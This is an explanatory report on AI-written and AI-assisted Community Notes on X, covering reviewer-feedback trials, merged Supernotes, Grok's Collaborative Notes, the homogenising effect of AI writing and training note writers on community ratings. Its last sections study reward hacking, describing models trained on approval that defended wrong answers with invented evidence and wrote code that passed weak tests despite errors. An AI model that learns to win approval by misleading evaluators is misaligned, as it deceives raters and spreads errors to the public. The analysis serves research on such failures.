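### A randomised trial among peer reviewers

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in academic peer review, with a comparison group that received no feedback. They built an AI critic for reviewers at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback.

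The system looked for three problems: vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 suggested comments, and further copies merged them, removed the wrong or petty ones, and formatted the rest. The feedback then had to pass automated tests, including one that checked that it did not merely repeat the review. Reviewers received it about an hour after submitting their reviews, and the paper's authors never saw it. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the system could not change their reviews.

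In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The reviewer received feedback that the paper already gave results for one Llama model, along with a question about what else they wanted to know. The reviewer then asked about a newer version and a particular dataset.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, compared with 7 for the others. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group, and reviewers' responses were slightly longer too. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

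Longer reviews are not necessarily better, so Thakkar and colleagues also asked two AI researchers to compare 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback, so the figure measures how well the advice worked when followed. But nearly three quarters of the reviewers given feedback left their reviews unchanged, and reviewers adopted only about 18% of the 69,836 suggestions.

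A critic that most people ignore may still be worth having at roughly 50 cents per review. Its comments were easier to accept than GPT-4's counterarguments because it mostly asked reviewers to make their own points more specific. It seldom told reviewers they had misread the paper, since Thakkar and colleagues required it to quote the paper as proof. A critic for Community Notes could follow the same rule and challenge a claim only when it can quote a source.

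ICML, another machine-learning conference, moved AI feedback to an earlier stage in 2026. Its assistant, built on Google's Gemini models, commented on each section of a paper before the authors submitted it.

### Supernotes: merging what people have already written

Criticism improves one author's note, but several authors may each know part of the answer. Three people had written notes on the medical debt post. One cited the Supreme Court's ruling against cancelling student loans. Another argued that Biden was already president and would never keep the promise. The third mentioned the administration's plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. All three notes remained at Needs More Ratings.

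De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, used a model to merge such notes. In this case, the merged note explained the limits on the president's power, added the credit-report plan and left out the jab about broken promises. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. It also sees how people rated those notes and which tags they chose.
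2. Software discards candidates that contain opinion or biased language, exceed X's length limit, or include a link that is broken or did not appear in the original notes.
3. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random sample of real contributors would rate each candidate. It uses the text of the post and the note, along with each rater's generosity i_u and viewpoint f_u.
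4. The bridging algorithm converts the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the Supernote.

The simulated vote resembles the one in the Habermas Machine, and Michiel Bakker worked on both. On posts that already had several notes, its pick matched the note real raters had scored highest 70% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. On posts with more than three notes, it matched 49% of the time.

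To test the merged notes, De and colleagues recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which. Participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the bridging algorithm's rating scale, they gave the Supernotes an average of 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58.

A smaller follow-up compared each Supernote with a random candidate from step 1. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. Choosing the right candidate therefore improves on merging alone.

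The 75.2% covers only posts for which De and colleagues' model predicted that the Supernote would beat every existing note and score above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. When scored on the participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Each note received only about five ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with so few ratings towards zero, so the Supernotes' low average doesn't necessarily mean the model's predictions were too high. More ratings might have raised some of the Supernotes above the threshold.

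Merging is best suited to rescuing notes that have stalled. The test did not allow a Supernote until an hour after the third human note, so merging cannot supply the first correction to a fast-moving rumour. It doesn't look for new evidence, a choice De and colleagues made partly to avoid adding errors. A mistake in the original notes can still pass into the merged one, and the simulated vote predicts only whether people will like the text. It is also unclear who should get credit, because contributors build their standing on X through notes that reach Helpful status, and a Supernote may draw on several authors.

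### How a Collaborative Note develops

In X's Collaborative Notes, the model writes first and people respond. Soham De, who led the work on Supernotes, also led the main study of this format, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. It describes the process as follows:

1. A top writer requests a note on a post.
2. The system collects the post, the replies, any images or video, and the existing notes. Grok assesses the post, checks sources and media, and writes a draft.
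3. Quality gates reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or score badly on a model's estimate of accuracy. Grok can try up to ten times before the system gives up.
4. Contributors rate the draft and can add written suggestions. The bridging algorithm needs at least five ratings before it can score the note.
5. The system considers a revision. It checks whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text would differ enough from the old. It readily replaces a version with Not Helpful status but seldom touches one with Helpful status unless that version turns out to be inaccurate.
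6. Each new version enters the system as a separate note and collects its own ratings. Contributors learn whether the system accepted their suggestions.
7. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

People have less control here than an author with a co-pilot. They can't edit the text, and the note doesn't need approval from the contributor who asked for it. A suggestion changes the note only if the system accepts it, so contributors' only guaranteed power is to rate the result badly. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that outside AI writers could get the same cycle of suggestions and revisions if it works well.

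### Which suggestions Grok adopts, and which ones help

De and colleagues analysed every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, three months after the launch. The data contain 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about 10,600 of these were written suggestions, an average of one per post.

GPT-5.5 sorted the suggestions by purpose. Of these, 40.1% challenged a claim in the note, 21.4% concerned the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note, and 15.7% added or asked for context. The rest criticised the sources (7.3%), expressed a personal opinion (6.7%), objected to AI-written notes in general (4.8%) or asked for changes to the wording (4.1%). Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing checkable.

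De and colleagues used Grok with X's own instructions to find out which suggestions made it into the next version. The new version reflected 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the requests about wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the personal opinions. Grok was also much more likely to use suggestions that said exactly what to change.

The types of suggestion Grok adopted most often weren't always linked to better scores. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions where Grok used at least one suggestion and both versions had a helpfulness score. Gains were larger when Grok had adopted a challenge to a claim (by 0.085), a comment about policy (0.086) or a change of wording (0.081). Criticism of sources and added context showed no clear effect. The result for policy comments is surprising, because some of them say the post needs no note, and a rewrite can do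 little about that. The category also includes complaints about notes that break the programme's rules.

Gains were also somewhat larger when at least one suggestion came from a very active rater, and smaller when one came from someone at a political extreme. Most participants were experienced. The average person who rated Collaborative Notes had given 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. They were also more politically polarised. X's rules may partly explain this, since at one point it accepted suggestions only from contributors who could already write notes.

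Overall, the last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with more revisions gained more. De and colleagues credit human feedback for the improvement. It probably contributed, but the data can't show how much. The system tends to revise drafts that have scored badly, and a draft that scored badly partly through bad luck will usually do better next time even if nobody improves it. Grok also gets another chance to research the post, perhaps after more facts have come out. A fair test would randomly assign some drafts to a revision in which Grok sees no suggestions.

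### Why better drafts still fail

Despite these gains, Collaborative Notes reach Helpful status far less often than notes written by people or AI writers alone. De and colleagues compared all three over the same months:

| | Collaborative Notes | AI writers | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that reached Helpful status | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Average number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

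Among notes that received a verdict, the collaborative ones also took longer to get it, counting from the first version.

The improvement is consistent with the low success rate because it is measured against each note's own first draft, while Helpful status requires a score of at least 0.40. A note that rises from 0.10 to 0.25 has improved a lot, but the public still won't see it. A gain of around 0.08, the size linked to particular suggestions, would bring a note to 0.40 only if it had already scored above 0.3.

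Few notes reach Helpful status, and some of the gap may come from how they are counted. If every version counts as a separate note in the 1.8% figure, a post whose fourth version succeeds adds three failures and one success. But this can't explain most of the gap. About 345 versions would then have reached Helpful status, and even if each was on a different post, only 3.3% of the 10,600 posts would have had a successful note.

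A shortage of raters is a more important cause. Half of the Collaborative Notes had no more than five raters across all their versions, well short of the ten or so that a note needs. Those notes would probably have failed however good they were. But even if all the successes came from the other half, the success rate there would be at most 6.5%, below the 9.0% for human notes, many of which also had few raters. So the notes with very few raters don't explain the whole gap either, although many of the rest may still have had fewer ratings than a typical human note.

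Revision makes the shortage of ratings worse. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. If ten people rate the first draft, the second needs about six new raters to get back to ten. This problem is specific to the format, whereas the general shortage of ratings affects all notes.

The data show that raters are scarce but don't explain why. Some contributors may avoid AI drafts on principle, as the objections to AI suggest. Others may feel they ought to write a suggestion and decide it is too much work. Or perhaps few people saw the posts.

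The last possibility is hard to separate from the idea that Collaborative Notes deal with harder posts. On 76.5% of the posts they address, no human author or AI writer had proposed a note of their own. These posts may make claims that are hard to check, be obscure, or not need a note, and any of these would lower the success rate. Topic choice does not seem to explain the lower rate, since Collaborative Notes did worse in every subject area De and colleagues examined, but posts on the same topic can still differ greatly in difficulty.

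About 2,500 of the posts also had a note from a human author or an AI writer. Researchers could compare the notes on these posts, as Li and Bakker did for AI writers, which would keep the difficulty and most of the audience constant. If they also compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, they could see whether the joint drafts themselves are weaker. Until someone does this, the 1.8% is poor evidence of how well people and Grok write together.

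The split ratings are the easiest problem to fix. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using the people who rated both to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed. X could also notify earlier raters when a new version appears, or make it clearer that people can rate without writing a suggestion.

For now, Collaborative Notes add little to what the public sees. They do reach posts that other notes miss, since 65.9% of posts with a Helpful Collaborative Note had no other Helpful note. But even on the generous count of 345 successes, that is only about 230 posts in three months, while R Street counted 5,673 Helpful notes from AI writers in seven months.

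## What happens to human style, viewpoint and knowledge

Collaborative Notes rarely reach the public, but notes written by AI alone now often do. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A habitual phrase or source that would hardly matter in one volunteer's notes can therefore appear across half of the notes people see.

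Critics often say that AI writing lacks human nuance. "Nuance" here covers at least four things: variety of wording, variety of viewpoint, first-hand or local knowledge, and people's willingness to keep contributing. Researchers can measure all four, and AI affects some more than others.

### Better texts that are more alike

To measure the diversity of a collection of texts, researchers usually convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Diversity is then one minus the average similarity between the embeddings.

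*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. About 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could first get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled each other more.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, asked at which stage a person can best prevent this. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In the first study, either six people or six copies of GPT-4 Turbo did all the work. Independent readers rated the AI stories more creative on average, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories. But the AI stories had a diversity score of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the human ones. Two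 AI stories written from the same prompt shared a plot in which a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

When revising, people often cut or completely changed parts of a story, while the models mostly reworded what was there and added detail.

In the second study, people took over one role and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. When people wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and stayed as creative as the all-AI ones. When people made the revisions, variety rose but creativity fell. When people only wrote the draft or only reviewed it, they added much less variety.

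Reviewing is the closest of these roles to what contributors do when they rate an AI note or suggest changes to a Collaborative Note. If the result carries over, comments on finished drafts would do little to make notes more varied, and people would have more influence by choosing the post and the point the note should make. Similarity is less of a problem in notes than in fiction, though, because notes on the same false claim should have much the same content.

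### Newer models and more careful prompts

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current models. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

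The students made small changes that moved their essays in many directions. The three models made larger changes, and all moved the essays in the same direction, towards a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. GPT-5 mini changed the essays most and Claude Haiku least.

Asking for smaller edits helped but did not solve the problem. The models changed essays the most when asked to complete or expand them. When asked for minimal edits, they still removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which made the essays less personal. Claude Haiku, told only to correct the grammar, reversed one student's argument. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and Haiku swapped "advantages" and "disadvantages".

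GPT-5 mini, which altered the essays most, is also the model Li and Bakker chose to write their notes. A writer who uses such a model as a co-pilot to polish a note needs to check the note's claims again afterwards.

Other studies have found similar effects. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 one. Li, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such gaps remain when researchers change the prompt or the model's settings to encourage variety. So newer models and better prompts have not removed the effect, although its size depends on both. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

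The shared style also has a cultural slant. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and saved them less time than they saved the Americans. Community Notes operates worldwide, so an AI-drafted note about an Indian festival or a Nigerian election could be correct and still read as if an outsider had written it.

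### From a writer's opinion to the model's

To measure variety of viewpoint, human judges or a model decide which position each text takes. Some studies also survey the writers afterwards to see whether their own opinions have changed.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

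Few commercial assistants argue for a side on purpose, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant that avoids open politics has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. The assistant may then pull writers towards the middle. In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini as they liked. About half of the 55 let the model write much of the text, and the share of neutral essays among these heavy users was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with the result.

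Because participants chose how much to use the model, people with weak opinions may have used it more, which could explain part of the extra neutrality. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. This fits the distinction between co-pilots that advise an author and those that write the draft.

Asking people to correct a model's draft may not give them back control of what it says. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, listed their reasons in bullet points and then expanded these into a paragraph. A model wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They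 edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly. Many may have been content with what they read, but a platform can't assume that a text expresses a person's view just because the person had a chance to change it.

### How AI notes differ from human notes

Experiments with essays and stories can only suggest what happens to notes. X publishes the notes themselves, so researchers can compare them directly. Li and Bakker did this for their own AI writer and the people who wrote about the same posts:

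| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 35.8 | 26.9 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Links per note | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Predicted toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Notes citing posts on X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Notes citing Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Notes citing Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |

The AI notes were longer and had a higher reading level, meaning they used longer words or sentences. This doesn't seem to have bothered raters, who called both kinds of note clear equally often. They described the AI notes as hard to understand in 8.8% of critical ratings, compared with 9.5% for human notes. But raters are experienced users, and ordinary readers may find tenth-grade text harder.

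The AI notes were less hostile, but their vocabulary was more negative, with a score of −0.279 against −0.086 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scoring tool mainly counts words with good or bad associations, so even a calm note about a massacre gets a low score. The scores are therefore weak evidence about tone.

R Street found similar differences across 24 AI writers. Their median note was 363 characters long, including links, while the median human note was 245. Every AI note contained a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. AI writers mostly cited news agencies, broadcasters and fact-checkers, while human writers often cited X itself and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams, because many human notes warn about such scams.

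Li and Bakker also checked the quality of the sources against Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. On its 0-to-5 scale for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human authors' sources 3.21. But the website had ratings for only 57.9% of the AI writer's links and 38.4% of the human links. Many of the rest led to social networks, so the comparison leaves out much of the material that people rely on, including both witnesses' posts and rumours.

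These averages show that AI notes differ from human notes, but not whether AI notes are more like each other than human notes are. Researchers could test this by measuring the similarity between notes on different posts, as Li, Hu and colleagues did with stories. AI notes may well be more alike, since X's Community Writer alone proposes a large share of all notes and drafts them with two versions of Grok.

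### What neutrality gains and loses

A neutral style helps a note under the bridging algorithm. A sarcastic remark about one party splits raters by viewpoint, which lowers the helpfulness score, and readers lose no information if it is left out. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters who explained their verdicts complained of opinion or speculation in 22.4% of ratings of AI notes and 26.7% of ratings of human notes, so the AI writer was somewhat better at avoiding it.

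The same habit does harm in an essay, which is meant to express the writer's opinion. If someone who believes that money brings happiness submits a balanced summary of both sides, their opinion is lost, even if readers like the summary.

Notes fall mostly, but not entirely, on the first side of this line, because a writer's viewpoint also affects which facts seem worth mentioning. The three contributors who wrote about Biden's promise on medical debt picked three different points, partly because they saw the promise differently. A single model might have found only one of them. Neutral wording can also make a note vague, as when it lists what each side says about a claim that is plainly false.

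Even a neutral note may not win agreement, because better wording makes little difference when one camp distrusts every source the note could cite. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its results. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly explained it. Both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached Helpful status.

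### Knowledge that a bot cannot look up

Local knowledge is harder to measure than style. One indication is how often people write a successful note on a post where an AI writer found no evidence. In Li and Bakker's experiment, this happened on about one in eight of the posts their program skipped for that reason. DiResta's election bot shows in more detail why an AI writer may find no evidence.

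The bot follows requests for notes about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections, which DiResta approves before they go to raters. It handles simple questions well, such as when polling places close, if it can open the official page. Often it can't, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Social networks block them too. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, anyone with an account can read the explanation, but the bot can't use it until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere.

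Governments could improve access by letting approved bots read their pages, and operators could pay for access to posts on X, as DiResta notes. Miller and colleagues report that both models in X's Community Writer can already search public posts, profiles, images and video on the platform. The difficulty therefore depends partly on who runs the bot, and X has an advantage over independent developers.

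A new rumour is harder to check because the evidence may not exist yet. DiResta's example is a video in which a ballot worker appears to do something strange. Such rumours follow familiar patterns, but some turn out to be true, so a model shouldn't label one false just because it resembles an earlier false rumour. Someone has to find out where the video comes from and ask the people who were there, but on election day the officials who could answer are busy running the election.

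In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA filled this gap with a website called Rumor Control. CISA staff were in touch with local officials and had time to publish explanations. Their work was mostly knowing whom to call, and a faster writer would not have replaced that.

Volunteers have only part of this advantage. Most were not at the polling place. A contributor who works there may know exactly what the video shows, but a note needs a source, and first-hand experience does not count as one. The contributor can link to a photograph or a colleague's post, which may be one reason people cite X so much more often than AI writers do.

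People can also pass on what they know without writing the note. Users who request a note can suggest posts on X as sources, and the Community Writer gives one of its models a list of the most frequent suggestions. If the Community Writer first looked at a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again after another 45 minutes, when users may have added information. In June 2026 it retried about 14,000 posts, and 58 of them ended up with a Helpful note. That is a small share, but a first attempt on these posts had already produced nothing. The list of frequent suggestions may also leave out a link that only one witness supplied.

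### Are people still writing?

All of this knowledge is lost if the people who have it stop contributing, and Li and colleagues warned in the 2025 proposal that AI writers might discourage them. The obvious measures are the number of human notes per month and the number of people who write them.

Community Notes had trouble keeping writers before AI writers arrived. According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, more than 280,000 people had written at least one note, but *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found high turnover among note writers.

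X users also gained an alternative in March 2025, when they could start asking Grok whether a post was true. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports on a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected participation from the three months before Grok's arrival. In the three months after it, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and other events could have contributed. Still, a fall in human notes during 2025 can't simply be attributed to AI writers, who started only in September.

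From then until March 2026, people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. R Street calls this stable and concludes that AI did not appear to be displacing human authors. But these data come from an early period. AI accounts wrote only 93 notes in September and never more than 12.7% of a month's total, so most volunteers would hardly have noticed them.

By June the AI share was far larger. Miller and colleagues give no total for human notes, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Over 28 days the Community Writer submitted about 40,000 notes, 41% of all proposals, so everyone else must have written about 58,000, or some 62,000 in a 30-day month. That total includes notes by other AI writers. If they wrote no more than about 7,500 of those notes, human output was still within R Street's range.

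Fewer human notes seem to reach the public, though. The Community Writer had about 3,600 Helpful notes in the same four weeks, or 52% of the total, which leaves about 120 a day for everyone else. R Street's figures for September to March work out at about 170 Helpful human notes a day, so the number would have fallen by about 30%, even with other AI writers counted as people. The true fall may be smaller, because the studies count slightly differently and raters had less time to judge the June notes. The daily number of Helpful notes also grew by 86% in the year to September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, everyone else's output was only about 11% below its level before AI writers.

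Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. This is true of the total number of notes and consistent with the number people write, but less consistent with the number of human notes that get published. The Community Writer is often the first to write a note on a post, and once raters have approved one note, they have less reason to rate another.

It is uncertain whether this will drive authors away. The fear is that fewer published notes will mean less reward, and less reward will mean fewer authors. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* tested the second step by comparing authors whose notes narrowly passed the publication threshold with authors whose notes narrowly missed it. It found no clear evidence that publication led people to write more, so losing that reward may not discourage them. Monthly totals could also hide a loss of authors, since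 a shrinking group of very active authors can keep the number of notes steady.

Wikipedia has divided the work the other way round. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, announced a strategy in which AI helps volunteers spot bad edits, translate articles and train newcomers, while people remain in charge of the content. That August, editors of the English edition adopted a rule letting administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references.

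A stricter policy on AI writing makes sense for an encyclopedia. Most Wikipedia edits appear at once, and an article can contain hundreds of claims, so volunteers have to find a model's mistakes after readers may have seen them. An AI draft of a Community Note is much easier to check because it contains only a claim or two and needs the approval of about ten people before the public sees it. Wikipedia's newcomers also learn mainly by writing. Newcomers to Community Notes begin by rating, so AI writers on X compete with established authors and don't take over the work that beginners start with.

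## Training the writer on people's ratings

Ratings on X help decide whether a note appears, but they can also train the model that writes later notes. Li and colleagues included this training in their 2025 proposal and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The share of notes that raters approve could rise whether the training is done well and produces more notes that people find useful, or is done badly and makes wrong notes harder for raters to catch.

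### From ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, software scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score is the reward. RLCF takes its reward from a prediction of how the community would vote:

1. Developers collect ratings of past notes, along with the generosity and viewpoint that the bridging algorithm has estimated for each rater.
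2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a given note on a given post.
3. The writer drafts a new note. The reward model predicts the votes of a varied group of raters, and software combines these into an expected helpfulness score i_n.
4. Training adjusts the writer so that drafts with a high expected i_n become more likely, and the cycle starts again.

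The votes have to be predictions because training takes far more drafts than volunteers could rate.

Steps 2 and 3 already existed when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. De and colleagues had built a vote predictor to choose among candidate Supernotes. On ratings it had not seen in training, it scored 0.85 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The predictor gives probabilities, which software turns into votes. If 100 raters each have a 60% chance of calling a note helpful, counting each rater's most likely answer gives 100 helpful votes, and this method had inflated the scores. De and colleagues instead drew each vote at random according to its probability, which gives about 60 helpful votes in this example.

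RLCF would use the predicted votes to train the writer, not just to choose among finished drafts. This is more powerful but also riskier, because over many rounds the writer can learn to produce kinds of draft that the reward model overrates, even kinds it would almost never have produced before training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, also uses a reward model, but it often relies on a small group of labellers who compare two answers and pick the better one. Suppose eight of ten labellers lean left. A partisan draft would get an average rating of 0.9 from the left and 0.2 from the right, while a balanced draft would get 0.7 from both. In a direct comparison, the partisan draft wins by eight votes to two. Under the bridging algorithm, with a baseline of 0.5 and ignoring the penalties, the partisan draft scores 0.05 and the balanced draft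 scores 0.20. RLCF corrects for a lopsided group of raters, but not for a mistake that both sides miss.

A writer can also improve from feedback without retraining. Fu and colleagues gave their health writer a written memory. After each note, a judge model assesses the whole process, and another model turns the assessment into a lesson on what to do, at which stage and in which cases. For example, a lesson might tell the writer to check the original source and the denominator whenever a post quotes a health statistic. The feedback came from a model, but lessons could also be drawn from people's ratings. An operator can read the lessons and delete a bad one, which is much easier than finding and removing a bad habit the model learned in training.

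### What X has disclosed about CN Grok

X has already trained a writer on Community Notes data. Its Community Writer drafts notes with Grok 4.20, a general model that follows long instructions, and CN Grok, a version of Grok that X trained further to improve its research, judgement and presentation. Miller and colleagues say the training uses information about what people found helpful in the past. CN Grok therefore needs only a short prompt that briefly advises it on what makes a good note and lets it decline if the post isn't misleading. If both models' drafts pass its filters, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's.

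Collaborative Notes may provide more feedback. Keith Coleman told Engadget that the format offers "continuous learning from community feedback", though he did not explain how.

X has published both prompts, the program's code and the training code for some of its simpler models. Miller and colleagues do not give CN Grok's training method, its reward, the amount of training data or any measure of accuracy. X may have used RLCF much as Li and colleagues described it, or it may have trained the model to imitate notes that reached Helpful status. Imitation would keep CN Grok close to existing notes, while training on a reward would push it towards whatever scores best, including kinds of note nobody has written before.

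It is also unclear how much the training helped. The Community Writer's success rate reflects both models and several filters, so it is weak evidence about CN Grok alone. X could find out fairly easily, because on a random 10% of posts the program could submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok one, and raters saw notes from both models on some of those posts. Miller and colleagues do not report how the two compared.

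Outside developers would struggle to run this experiment. Anyone can download the ratings, but X prohibits using its content or programming interfaces to train or fine-tune a foundation model, the kind of large general model that a writer runs on. X's own Community Writer follows the same submission rules as any other bot, but X can apparently train it in a way that it forbids to competitors.

### How approval and accuracy can part

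Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and accuracy is only part of that. *Fact-check?* (2026) counted the reasons raters gave for their ratings of 7,944 notes that flagged posts as misleading after users had asked whether the posts were true. Among the "not helpful" ratings, 54.3% were tagged "not needed" and 29.4% were tagged "incorrect". Training on these ratings would teach a writer more about which posts people want corrected than about getting the facts right.

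Raters also can't object to errors they don't notice. The bridging algorithm may make this worse. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes how it excludes raters whose votes consistently disagree with the final status of notes. This removes careless and hostile raters, but it could also remove an expert who regularly rejects popular notes with subtle mistakes.

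Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 900 accurate and 100 inaccurate. Raters approve 70% of the accurate drafts and 20% of the inaccurate ones, so the public sees 630 accurate notes and 20 inaccurate ones. The approval rate is 65%, and 3.1% of the published notes are inaccurate.

Now suppose training makes the drafts more persuasive but no more accurate, and raters approve 60% of the inaccurate ones. The approval rate rises to 69%, which looks like progress, but all 40 of the additional published notes are inaccurate. The public now sees 60 inaccurate notes, or 8.7% of those published.

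Better notes could have produced the same rise in approval:

| | Before training | After training that improves accurate drafts | After training that disguises errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate drafts that raters approve | 70% | 74.4% | 70% |
| Inaccurate drafts that raters approve | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| All drafts that raters approve | 65% | 69% | 69% |
| Published notes that are wrong | 3.1% | 2.9% | 8.7% |

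X's public data contain the approval rate but not the accuracy of each note, so the two kinds of training would look the same in that data. More accurate drafting could make up for the more persuasive errors, but the improvement would have to be large. If raters approve 60% of inaccurate drafts, the writer would need to get 96.4% of its drafts right, instead of 90%, to bring the share of approved notes that are wrong back to 3.1%.

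### A disputed experiment on learning to mislead

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval has this effect on two small models. One, built on Meta's Llama 2, read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short programs.

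For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers, and the other imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

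| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests despite containing errors.

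The increases of 18 to 24 points are smaller than the 40-point increase in the 1,000-draft example. If approval of inaccurate drafts rose by 24 points, from 20% to 44%, 6.5% of approved drafts would be inaccurate, still about twice the original share.

But the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog post for the ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the reading model could not learn to be right. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could only favour arguments that sounded good. When they repeated the training with the original setup, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the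 time.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, gave the full story to both the writer and the reward model, and let the writer reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Training on approval now made the model much more truthful, reversing the original result.

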